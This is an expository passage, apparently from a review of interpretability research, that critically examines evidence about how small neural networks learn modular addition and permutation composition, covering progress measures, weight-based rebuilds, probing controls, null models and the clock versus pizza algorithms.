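Nanda and colleagues used the two logit filters to define two losses that they could track during training. For the restricted loss, they kept only the constant term and the waves in a+b at the five key frequencies. For the excluded loss, they deleted only the key frequencies and measured the loss on just the training pairs. They reasoned that memorised answers are spread over all frequencies, so deleting five should barely affect them, while a network that relies on the key frequencies should become unable to answer even the training pairs.

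| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The training loss is also flat during circuit formation, but the excluded loss rises, which indicates that the network increasingly relies on the key frequencies for pairs it had already memorised. The excluded loss did not rise in a run without weight decay. Chughtai and colleagues found the same three phases in a network that combines permutations of five objects, where grokking also came only after the restricted loss had started to fall.

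To see how well the two measures separate memorisation from the algorithm, suppose a network with p = 113 has memorised 30% of the pairs and learned nothing else. On a training pair, it gives the right answer a logit of 20 and every other answer a logit of 0. On any other pair, it gives every answer a logit of 0. Its training loss is 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. Deleting the five key frequencies raises this to only about 4.0 × 10⁻⁷, so the excluded loss correctly indicates that the network memorised its training pairs.

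In the restricted version of this network, the filter averages over pairs with the same sum, which spreads the memorised answers to pairs outside the training set. If 30% of the pairs with each sum are training pairs, the right answer gets the highest logit for every pair, so the restricted accuracy is 100%. However, the margin is only 0.26, and the restricted loss is 4.2, not far below chance.

Nanda and colleagues also plot restricted accuracy and interpret it as evidence that the network learns to generalise before it removes the noise. The example shows that high restricted accuracy alone cannot support this, because a network that only memorises could have it too. A restricted loss far below chance and a rising excluded loss are both much better evidence.

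*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) measures the timing in 29 transformer runs, using a filter that treats each pair separately and acts on the waves in the candidate answer c. On average, the restricted loss reached the midpoint of its fall 1,966 steps before grokking (standard deviation 647), and the excluded loss reached the midpoint of its rise 1,026 steps before grokking (standard deviation 646). Treating pairs separately avoids the averaging problem. However, both losses use training pairs, and a memorised answer partly survives this filter too. In the artificial example, the restricted loss on training pairs would be 3.1, compared with 4.73 for a uniform guess.

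The restricted loss can also give much less warning on other tasks. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) adapted it to networks that judge whether two numbers are both even or both odd. It began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did. That is short compared with the delay in one example run, where the network fitted its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy more than 9,000 epochs later.

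Lin and Wang detected a change in that run much earlier by another method. They briefly raised or lowered the weight decay at different times and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalised. Before about epoch 5,000, the size of the change in weight decay had no consistent effect. After about epoch 5,500, a larger increase reliably brought generalisation forward and a larger decrease delayed it. Something relevant to generalisation had therefore changed while the restricted loss was still flat.

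### Choosing the frequencies afterwards

Nanda and colleagues find the key frequencies from the last map of the fully trained network, then compute the restricted and excluded loss at earlier points in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes this order as the typical way to build a progress measure, a quantity that tracks a mechanism as it forms.

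The analyst picks these frequencies because the finished network uses them, so the restricted loss has to end low and the excluded loss has to end high. The curves can show when this happened and whether it happened gradually. They can miss frequencies that the network relied on for a while and then stopped using, since those would not be in the final set. The analyst can compute the curves only after training, because the frequencies are not known until then.

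Nanda and colleagues mention an alternative to choosing frequencies in this way, which is to compute the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies at each point in training and take the highest. They report that the resulting curves are broadly similar but don't show them. This suggests that the choice of frequencies did not create the pattern. The analyst must still know that the network will use Fourier modes, and the method doesn't solve what Nanda and colleagues list as an open problem, predicting when grokking will occur.

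*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that require no knowledge of the task's structure and reports that they also detect hidden progress on modular addition, but these measures are harder to connect to a particular algorithm. A measure built from key frequencies can show that a particular algorithm is forming, but only if someone has already worked out that algorithm.

### Comparing with random frequencies

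Nanda and colleagues hardly need a control with random frequencies for their transformer, since deleting all 51 other frequencies did not hurt its performance. Such a control matters more for networks that spread their computation over many frequencies.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* makes this comparison in networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and p = 31, which leaves only 15 frequencies. It ranks the frequencies by total strength in the first-layer weights and averages the random results over 20 draws for each network. The test changes the input weights, so it intervenes earlier than any of the Fourier ablations on the transformer, and everything after those weights receives the altered signal.

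The table gives accuracy on unseen pairs, averaged over five runs, for networks trained in two ways. The standard networks use backpropagation with Adam, a common optimiser. In the equalised networks, the researchers rescale the learning signal to the same size for every neuron in the first layer.

| | 4 frequencies | 8 frequencies | 12 frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: keep strongest | 0.57 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
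| Standard: keep random | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Standard: remove strongest | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Standard: remove random | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Equalised: keep strongest | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Equalised: keep random | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Equalised: remove strongest | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Equalised: remove random | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

In every run, and for every number of frequencies from 2 to 14, the strongest frequencies mattered more than random ones. So it matters which frequencies are chosen, as well as how many. But removing random frequencies also hurts performance, partly because the two sets overlap: a random eight of the 15 frequencies include, on average, more than four of the strongest eight. With a larger p, the control would separate the strongest frequencies from random ones more sharply.

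The intervention may also lower accuracy by making neurons respond at the wrong times, even though the frequencies they need are still present. In the standard networks, a neuron's strongest frequency has on average only 67% of the power in its input weights. Removing the rest changes how much input the neuron receives and therefore when it switches on.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* also counts how many of the strongest frequencies are needed to recover 95% of a network's test accuracy. The average is 6.7 for standard training and 9.3 for deep feedback control, a learning rule in which a controller pushes the output towards a target and each layer learns from the resulting change in its activity. The paper describes both as a small set of frequencies, which is generous for 9.3 out of 15, a much larger share than the five out of 56 in the transformer.

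Waves in a+b−c also fit the logits of these networks less closely, explaining 57% of the variance for standard training, 42% for equalised training and 90% for deep feedback control. Yet for the standard and equalised networks, the waves fitted to the training pairs classified every unseen pair correctly on their own. Perfect accuracy is easy to reach here, because any sum of such waves with positive weights has its maximum at the right answer.

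The large residual could contain a second method. To check, the researchers compared the residuals of standard networks trained from different random weights. The correlation was only 0.235, which they interpreted as little evidence for a shared second computation. However, the full logits of such networks correlate at only 0.446, even though all of the networks appear to use the same Fourier method. A low correlation between residuals is therefore weak evidence that the residuals share no method.

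The number of components left after removal also depends on the training method, even when the networks appear to use the same algorithm. When the researchers widened the first layer to 2,048 neurons and removed as many as they could while keeping test accuracy at 95%, 33 to 98 neurons remained in the standard networks and 138 to 229 in the equalised ones.

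## Rebuilt networks that outperform the original

The filters on Nanda and colleagues' transformer left its answers correct. Swaroop's rebuild, however, changes nearly every answer of the networks trained with 30% wrong labels, raising their accuracy from 0.40% to 95.8%. He concludes that the networks encode the algorithm while they are still memorising, and that grokking only sharpens it. To judge that conclusion, we need to know how much of the 95.8% comes from the networks and how much from the ideal waves.

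### The experiment

Swaroop trained his 256-neuron ReLU networks on 30% of the 9,409 pairs. He replaced between 0 and 30% of the labels with random wrong ones and trained 15 networks at each noise level. He saved each network when it first reached 99% accuracy on its training data (the point of memorisation) and again at the end of training.

From each neuron, he took the leading frequency ν and the phases of the weights for a, for b and for the output, and replaced the weights with

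$$s\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\nu a}{97}-\varphi_a\right),\qquad s\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\nu b}{97}-\varphi_b\right),\qquad \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\nu c}{97}-\varphi_{\text{out}}\right),$$

where s is a square wave of height 1, and the biases are zero. Of the combinations of cosines and square waves he tried, this one did best at high noise, and the table gives its accuracy on unseen pairs.

| Wrong labels | Network, end of training | Rebuild, end of training | Network at memorisation | Rebuild at memorisation |
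|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 0.00% | 85.2% |
| 5% | 92.7% | 99.8% | 0.00% | 84.9% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% | 0.01% | 84.0% |
| 15% | 20.7% | 99.2% | 0.02% | 82.9% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 98.5% | 0.04% | 78.0% |
| 25% | 1.2% | 97.4% | 0.04% | 72.9% |
| 30% | 0.40% | 95.8% | 0.10% | 67.6% |

As a control, Swaroop applied the same procedure to random weights. The rebuilt networks then scored about 1/97, or 1%, which is chance.

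The memorising networks score well below chance, probably because each answer appears exactly once in every row and column of the addition table. If c is the right answer for an unseen pair (a, b), no correctly labelled training pair with the same a or the same b has the answer c. A network that tends to reuse memorised answers for pairs that share a number will therefore favour wrong answers. Wrong labels break this pattern, which would explain why the score rises slightly with label noise. The rebuild reproduces none of this, although it is the most distinctive feature of these networks' behaviour on unseen pairs.

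### One frequency is enough

The ideal formula can give the right answer with a single frequency, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the network behind it. Let d = c − a − b be the difference between a candidate answer c and the correct sum a + b. A single frequency k gives this candidate the score cos(2πkd/p), which equals 1 only if kd is a multiple of p. If p is prime and k is not a multiple of p, this happens only when d is a multiple of p, so the right answer scores 1 and every other candidate scores less.

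The same holds for any sum of waves with positive coefficients, because

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi kd}{p}\right)\le\sum_k\alpha_k ,$$

and the two sides are equal only at d = 0. The coefficients affect the margin but not which answer comes first. With one frequency and p = 97, the margin is only 0.002, but accuracy is still 100%.

Both conditions matter. For p = 96, frequency 3 alone gives the same score to the right answer and to one that is off by 32. With a negative coefficient, the right answer can score lower than a wrong one. For p = 7, subtracting frequency 2 from frequency 1 gives the right answer a score of 0 and the answers on either side of it a score of 0.85.

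Even an inaccurate network can produce positive coefficients. Suppose a network with p = 113 gives its chosen answer a logit of 1 and all the others 0. It is right for 10% of the pairs, and its errors are spread evenly over the 112 nonzero distances from the correct answer. A least-squares fit gives every wave the same small positive coefficient. The fitted formula from any five frequencies is therefore right for every pair, although it agrees with the network on only 10% of them and explains less than 0.1% of the variance in the logits. The formula would be just as accurate for any network of this kind that does even slightly better than chance.

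A fitted formula's perfect accuracy is therefore almost no evidence about the network. Nanda and colleagues' five-wave fit is good evidence because it explains 95% of the variance in the logits, and a formula could easily give the right answers without doing that.

### What the network has to supply

Swaroop's rebuild approximates the formula when the phases satisfy φ_out = φ_a + φ_b. Averaged over random input phases, one rebuilt neuron then adds (2/π²)cos(2πν(a+b−c)/97) to the logit for c, which is a wave from the formula with a positive coefficient. A single neuron is unreliable because its contribution to the right answer averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.68. The signal grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number, so a wide enough network gets every answer right.

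Swaroop also built such networks from scratch, choosing the input phases at random and setting the output phases to their sum. With 256 neurons, these networks score 98.5%, so the ideal waves and the phase rule are enough for high accuracy without any trained weights. The extraction mainly tests whether the trained network's phases follow the rule.

The output phases do not need to match their ideal values closely for the rebuild to perform well. If an output phase is off by an angle ε, the neuron's average contribution shrinks by a factor of cos ε, while the noise stays about the same. If r is the average of cos ε, 256 such neurons perform roughly like 256r² perfect ones. At memorisation, the rebuild from cleanly trained networks scores 85.2%, about the same as 150 perfect neurons would. This gives r = 0.77, which means the phases are typically off by about 40 degrees. At 30% noise, the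 same estimate gives about 50 degrees. If the phases were unrelated, r would be zero and the rebuild would score at chance, as it does for random weights.

The random-weight control therefore supports the finding that memorising networks contain information about the right phases, and that wrong labels in the training data reduce this information. In the ReLU networks that Swaroop examined in more detail, 16% of the neurons already had the same leading frequency in all three sets of weights. If the weights were unrelated, we would expect about one neuron in 2,300 to do so.

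But the information is faint at memorisation, when none of the neurons passes Swaroop's threshold for a periodic neuron. The leading wave in the weights for *a* is on average 2.57 times as high as the average wave, and for random weights this ratio is typically between 2 and 3. If the remaining waves resemble those of random weights, the leading one holds only about 11% of the power. The rebuilt network keeps only the leading wave and gives it the same height in every neuron.

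Swaroop also tried a version that takes the heights, vertical offsets and biases from the trained network instead of idealising them. For cleanly trained networks at memorisation, this reduces the rebuild's accuracy from 85% to 55%, while the network itself scores 0%, so much of the 85% comes from the idealisation. By the end of training, the choice hardly matters, changing accuracy only from 95.8% to 95.1% even at 30% noise.

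"Encoded" can therefore mean two things. It can mean that the weights contain enough information for someone who knows the algorithm to reconstruct a working version, or that the network already runs the algorithm but its memorised answers hide the result. The experiment establishes only the first. Grokking might strengthen a computation that already runs, or it might assemble one from weights that had only drifted towards the right phases.

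### A network that the rebuild breaks

A rebuilt network can also fail when the original succeeds. Swaroop trained three networks with tanh, an S-shaped activation function, instead of ReLU. These networks answer 99.6% of unseen questions correctly and their weights are strongly periodic, but the rebuilt versions answer only 0.8% correctly.

The reason lies in the settings of the rebuild. Write A and B for the two square-wave inputs to a neuron, each of which is +1 or −1. With no bias, the two activation functions give

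$$\operatorname{ReLU}(A+B)=\tfrac12(1+A+B+AB),\qquad \tanh(A+B)=\tfrac{\tanh 2}{2}(A+B).$$

The ReLU output contains the product AB, which the algorithm needs to form waves in a+b. The rebuilt tanh network only adds a function of a to a function of b, so it can't form these waves, however well the phases match. With cosine inputs, the tanh output is no longer a simple sum, but the wave in a+b still cancels.

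A bias would restore the product, with a sign that depends on the sign of the bias. This may explain why Swaroop found that the output phase in the tanh networks is close to φ_a + φ_b for some neurons and differs from it by half a cycle for others, since changing the sign shifts the phase by half a cycle. He leaves the algorithm of these networks to future work, so this explanation is untested. Even so, the rebuild's low score is weak evidence about whether the tanh weights contain the algorithm, because the rebuild removes something that tanh neurons need.

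### Tests that are harder to pass

A more demanding test is to check whether the rebuild and the network make the same mistakes. Swaroop's noisy networks suit this test because they make many mistakes, and at 30% noise the rebuild clearly fails it. For cleanly trained networks, the two agree on at least 99.8% of unseen pairs, but only because both are nearly always right. When a network makes no mistakes, one can instead compare its confidence on individual pairs with the rebuild's, or measure the variance explained.

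Another option is to keep the network's own values for the chosen components and remove everything else. This can fail where an ideal formula would succeed. Furuta and colleagues' subtraction network did badly when reduced to its key frequencies, whereas a subtraction formula with positive coefficients would have made no errors.

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to networks trained on some wrong labels. The networks had neurons that square their input and were trained on half of the pairs, 35% of which had random labels. Without regularisation, the networks memorised the wrong labels and still answered nearly all unseen pairs correctly. The researchers then ranked the neurons by periodicity, measured by how strongly a few frequencies dominated their weights, and removed them one at a time. When they removed the least periodic neurons first,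 the networks lost the memorised wrong labels but still did well on unseen pairs. When they started with the most periodic neurons, accuracy on unseen pairs fell and the memorised labels survived. The remaining neurons kept their trained weights, so the result shows how the trained network divides memorisation and generalisation among its neurons.

With enough weight decay, Doshi and colleagues' networks gave the correct answer even for training pairs with wrong labels. One can tell from these answers alone that the general method determines the network's output.

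Swaroop's removal test, in which silencing the non-periodic neurons hardly mattered, covers only networks trained without wrong labels. If the noisy networks also run the algorithm but memorised answers mask it, removing their non-periodic neurons should raise accuracy on unseen pairs. Networks at memorisation have no clearly periodic neurons to keep, but one could keep only each neuron's leading wave, at its original height. A rise in accuracy would then be much stronger evidence than the success of an ideal rebuild.

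### Information that a network contains but may not use

Researchers who study language models have faced the same problem with probes. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property. But the probe may have done much of the computation itself, and the network may never use the information.

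In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They assigned a random label to every word in the vocabulary and trained the probe to predict it. Since these labels have no linguistic meaning, the probe has to memorise them. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and random labels with 71.2%. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the second probe memorised more of the random labels, its high score on parts of speech is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

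*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control gives "love" one fixed label, whereas the real task requires the probe to distinguish the noun from the verb. A control works best when it matches the shortcut the probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will recover the answer. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting the position. One control therefore assigns random labels by position, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control.

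Swaroop's extraction does not learn from correct answers, so it cannot memorise them as a probe can. Its advantage is that the algorithm is built into its form. A control closer to Hewitt and Liang's would apply the extraction to networks that had memorised a table of entirely random answers. Networks with random weights differ from those that memorised the addition table in having had neither training nor exposure to that table. Networks trained on random answers would separate these two differences, because they would have been trained but not on the addition table.

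Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. In synthetic tests, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could recover a property with high accuracy even when the network's task did not require it. To test whether a network uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the information and measured the effect. They trained a linear probe on the activations, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions. The language model BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any deletion.

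| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Words predicted after removing the property | Words predicted after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe can easily detect the start of a phrase, but removing that information does no harm. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal. The last row shows why the random comparison is necessary. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing the same number of random dimensions did nearly as much damage.

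The removal method can also mislead. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that the original method had a smaller effect than random deletion in two of three cases, but this did not happen with two methods that were more precise.

The excluded loss is a test of this kind for modular addition. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, it began to rise only after memorisation, so until then the network could answer its training pairs without the key frequencies. If Swaroop's networks behave similarly, the phases he extracts at memorisation are present before the network depends on them. The two architectures differ, so only a removal test on his own networks could show whether this is true.

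### Null models

A null model is a system that lacks the mechanism in question. If a method finds the mechanism there too, its success on the real network means little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should test every kind of explanation against null models. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. The paper cites similar false findings that several methods, including sparse autoencoders, produced on random neural networks.

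It proposes a simple test. Apply the method to the trained network and to B null networks, and compare the scores T:

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{null networks with } T_{\text{null}}\ge T_{\text{observed}}\}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative, using 100 random versions of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model do far better than guessing, but none are statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers are distinguishable. A random network can preserve much of the information already in the words, so a probe can recover that information without the network having computed anything.

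The choice of null model determines which explanation the test can rule out. To test probes that predict a place's location from its name, the paper randomised the main layers of a small language model but kept its trained word embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and probes could still recover about 38% after the random layers. Only the excess over those figures can come from the trained layers.

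Swaroop's ReLU networks reach 85% accuracy when rebuilt with ideal waves, compared with 1% for random weights, so the waves do not produce high accuracy from just any weights. This comparison cannot show whether the original networks use the information they contain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classes this gap between having information and using it as a mismatch between what a study measures and what it claims.

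Comparison with a null model also does not distinguish between explanations that both pass. The paper gives the example of a system that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two parts and outputs 1 if either part is 1. Each part alone reproduces the output perfectly, so an explanation that names only the first part fits as well as one that names only the second. Setting the first part to 1 while the input is 0 shows that the second explanation is wrong, because it predicts an output of 0 and the system outputs 1. Swaroop's rebuilds of cleanly trained networks are similarly ambiguous, because square-wave and cosine inputs both give nearly perfect accuracy.

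## Different algorithms built from the same components

Two explanations of a network can include the same frequencies but differ on how the network uses them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Some had ordinary trained attention, like the network Nanda and colleagues studied. In others, the researchers fixed the attention so that both inputs always had the same weight. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy, but the researchers concluded that the two kinds add in different ways.

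### The clock and the pizza

Zhong and colleagues call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock, because it adds angles the way one adds hours on a clock. It has to multiply the waves for a and b, which attention can do. A network with fixed attention can only add the two embeddings before they reach the neurons, so it needs another method. One such method, the pizza algorithm, has four steps.

1. The embedding places a and b on a circle, as in the clock.
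2. The network averages the two points. With ω = 2πk/p, the midpoint is cos(ω(a−b)/2) times the point at angle ω(a+b)/2.
3. The neurons double the midpoint's angle. They can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons with opposite weights add up to an absolute value.
4. The last map compares the result with each candidate answer c, as in the clock.

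On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock, and doubling that angle gives 4, which is their sum. The midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8 o'clock, and doubling that gives 16, which is also 4 on the clock. All midpoints for one answer therefore lie on a line through the centre, and the points nearest that line form two opposite pizza slices. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 add up to 8 while 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have the same midpoint.

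When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs have midpoints close to the centre, which makes their logits small:

$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p},\qquad Q_{\text{pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

For p = 59, the extra factor falls from 1 when a = b to 0.027 for the most nearly opposite pairs.

The clock and pizza algorithms both use frequency k in the embedding and in the logits, so a list of frequencies is not enough to tell them apart. Some reconstructions have the same problem. For example, the restricted loss averages the logits over all pairs with the same sum. In a pizza network, this replaces the extra factor with its average, about 0.64, and leaves exactly the logits of a clock.

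### Comparing the formulas on one circle

Zhong and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the planes in which the embedding forms a circle. They then kept only the part of the embedding in one of these planes and ran the rest of the network as usual, a procedure they call circle isolation. In a network with fixed attention, they compared all 205,379 logits with both formulas.

| Frequency of the isolated circle | Variance explained by the clock | Variance explained by the pizza |
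|---|---|---|
| 17 | 75.4% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 75.6% | 99.2% |
| 44 | 75.4% | 99.3% |

Without the pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have seemed like a reasonable fit. But even if a network followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula would explain about 80% of its variance on this measure, because the two formulas differ only by a factor that is never negative. The gap between the two columns is therefore much better evidence than either column alone. Zhong and colleagues report this comparison only for the network with fixed attention.

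The same reasoning applies to Nanda and colleagues' transformer. If its logits followed the pizza formula at every key frequency, waves in a+b−c could explain at most 8/π², or 81%, of their variance. The waves explain 95%, so the logits are closer to those of the clock algorithm. The 63.9% fit in another of the team's networks is below the 81% limit, so it doesn't rule out the pizza algorithm.

The network with fixed attention answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly with a single circle, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a−b, as the pizza account predicts. With the first three circles it reached 91.4%, although a footnote in the same paper gives 99.7% for the three main circles. The network with trained attention reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with a single circle did not depend on a−b.

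The 32.8% figure also shows that the error left by a 99% fit can be large enough to change which answer scores highest. For odd p the extra factor is always positive, so the exact pizza formula scores the right answer highest for every pair, even with one circle. But its margin is at most 0.006, while the unexplained 0.8% of the variance corresponds to a typical error of 0.045 per logit. Using several circles helps by widening the margin.

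The embedding contained three more circles, each at twice the frequency of a main one. When Zhong and colleagues isolated them, the formula −cos(ω(a−b))cos(ω(a+b−c)), with ω taken from the main circle, explained over 97% of the logit variance. These circles raise the correct answer's logit when a and b are nearly opposite on the main circle and lower it when they are close together. They could therefore compensate for the pizza algorithm's weakness, but removing all three lowers the trained network's accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%.

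The weights provide separate evidence for step 3. Zhong and colleagues examined a pizza network with two hidden layers and no attention. Removing the second layer's ReLU left accuracy at 100% and slightly lowered the loss, so the angle had to double in the first layer. For one circle, they wrote out the 44 first-layer neurons that carried it and summed them, weighted by their output weights. The sum closely followed a wave at twice the midpoint's angle.

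### Two measures for classifying networks

To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit Q responds to small changes in the two embeddings. It is the average cosine similarity between the gradients

$$\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial \mathbf E_a}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial \mathbf E_b}$$

over 100 random choices of a, b and c. A pizza depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so the gradients are equal and the measure is 1. In an exact clock with one frequency, the similarity for a pair is cos(ω(a−b)), which averages zero over all pairs.

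Distance irrelevance uses only the logits of the right answers. It divides their average standard deviation among pairs with the same difference a−b by their standard deviation over all pairs:

$$q=\frac{\frac1p\sum_{d}\operatorname{std}\left(Q_{a,\,a+d,\,2a+d}\mid a\right)}{\operatorname{std}\left(Q_{a,\,b,\,a+b}\mid a,b\right)}.$$

In an exact pizza, the right answer's logit depends only on a−b, so q is 0.

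| | Fixed attention | Trained attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Both measures separate networks that have the same kind of circular embedding, but they need careful interpretation. A network with fixed attention receives only the sum of the embeddings, apart from a direct path for the second input, so its design almost guarantees symmetric gradients. The network with trained attention scores 33.36% on gradient symmetry, well above the zero that an exact clock would score.

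Distance irrelevance is undefined for an exact clock, because the right answer has the same logit for every pair and its formula becomes 0/0. In a real clock network, it describes variation that the clock formula leaves out. Zhong and colleagues unexpectedly found that, on isolated circles, this variation depends on a+b. They suspect that the final comparison with c is imprecise when only one circle is available.

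The measures are more informative when the network's design does not determine the result. Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer of width 1,024 with ordinary attention, and after several attempts obtained one with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which they classify as a pizza. They also trained networks that mixed trained and fixed attention in different proportions. As the share of trained attention increased, networks tended to become clocks rather than pizzas, and wider networks needed a larger share to become clocks.

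Most of Zhong and colleagues' networks fit neither description. Among the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs, only 34% had circular embeddings. For transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The other embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which they left for later study.

### Whether the clock network is a clock

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025) that both designs learn the same algorithm. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons by frequency, and applied principal component analysis to the neurons' inputs before ReLU. They show one group from each network. In both groups, two components explain over 99% of the variance, and the points for different pairs fill a disc.

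We would expect the disc if the neurons received midpoints. In a clock, they would receive points on a ring, because every pair with the same sum would land on the same spot. A ring also needs only two components, so the evidence against the clock is the filled shape, not the 99%. For comparison, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained a network that receives the two embeddings side by side, and found that four components each explained about 25% of the variance.

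Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove a theorem about neurons whose input is a wave in a plus a wave in b at the same frequency. The neurons' inputs form the disc if the two waves have equal phases in every neuron, and a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) if the phases are independent. The torus records the positions of a and b separately. The theorem rules out the clock's ring only because they assume that no neuron receives a product of waves, so its relevance depends on how well trained networks fit that assumption. They say that the assumption holds in the overwhelming majority of cases, and conclude that the clock does not occur naturally.

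The shared disc does not explain why the two networks' logits depend differently on a−b. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that form products of waves. A 99% fit could still miss a small product term, and the isolated circles show that even a 1% residual can affect the answers.

### Networks that combine permutations

A similar dispute concerns networks that combine permutations. A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them, and there are 120 such permutations. Given two permutations a and b, the network has to output the permutation ab, which has the same effect as applying b and then a.

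Chughtai and colleagues claim that the network uses their matrix version of the clock, which multiplies the matrices for a and b and scores each candidate c by a trace. They found two sets of matrices, or representations, in their main network. The "sign" representation is a single number, +1 if an even number of swaps produces the permutation and −1 if an odd number does. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Its trace for a candidate c is the number of objects that c puts in the same place as ab, minus one, so the right answer scores 4 and wrong answers score at most 2.

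| Test on the main network | Result |
|---|---|
| Fit the logits with the two traces | 84.8% of variance |
| Fit the input weights with the two representations | Nearly 100% |
| Fit the output weights with them | 94% |
| Fit the 119 "standard" neurons with matrices for a, b and ab | 88% of variance, 11.3% from ab |
| Remove the standard matrices for ab from the neurons | Loss rises from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55 |
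| Replace the neurons with the matrix entries for ab | Loss falls to 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

They also changed the basis of the neurons' activations and recovered the standard matrices with an error below 10⁻⁸. Their description suggests that they first projected the activations onto combinations of these matrix entries. If so, a near-perfect match requires only that all 16 entries be present, so it does not show that the network obtained them by multiplying matrices.

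*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different mechanism, based on cosets, for networks trained on the same task. A coset here is a set of permutations with something in common, such as the 24 permutations that move object 1 to place 3.

A simple construction shows how a network could use cosets without ever multiplying two matrices. Each of the five places is assigned a different number. To check whether ab moves object i to place k, the network takes the number of the place to which b moves i and subtracts the number of the place from which a moves an object to k. The difference is zero exactly when ab moves i to k. A pair of ReLU neurons computes the absolute value of this difference, and the output weights subtract it from the score of every answer that moves i to k. With 25 such pairs, one for each combination of i and k, only the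 right answer has nothing subtracted from its score.

If we average this construction over different ways of numbering the places, each misplaced object lowers a candidate's score by the same amount. The score then depends only on how many objects the candidate puts in the right place, so it equals the standard trace up to scaling and an added constant. The input weights also fit the standard representation, because any function of where one object goes is a constant plus a combination of the standard matrix entries. Even the sign representation only distinguishes two cosets, the even and the odd permutations.

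The fits and removals in the table therefore cannot distinguish between the two accounts. Removing the standard part of the neurons would also destroy the coset construction. One test that could distinguish them would swap one permutation for another in the same coset and check whether a neuron responds the same way. Stander and colleagues ran causal experiments to confirm their circuit, including ablations and interchange interventions, which replace an activation with its value on another input.

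This work found cosets under identical training conditions and refuted the claim that matrix composition is universal, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). Wu and colleagues later offered a revised account of these group networks.

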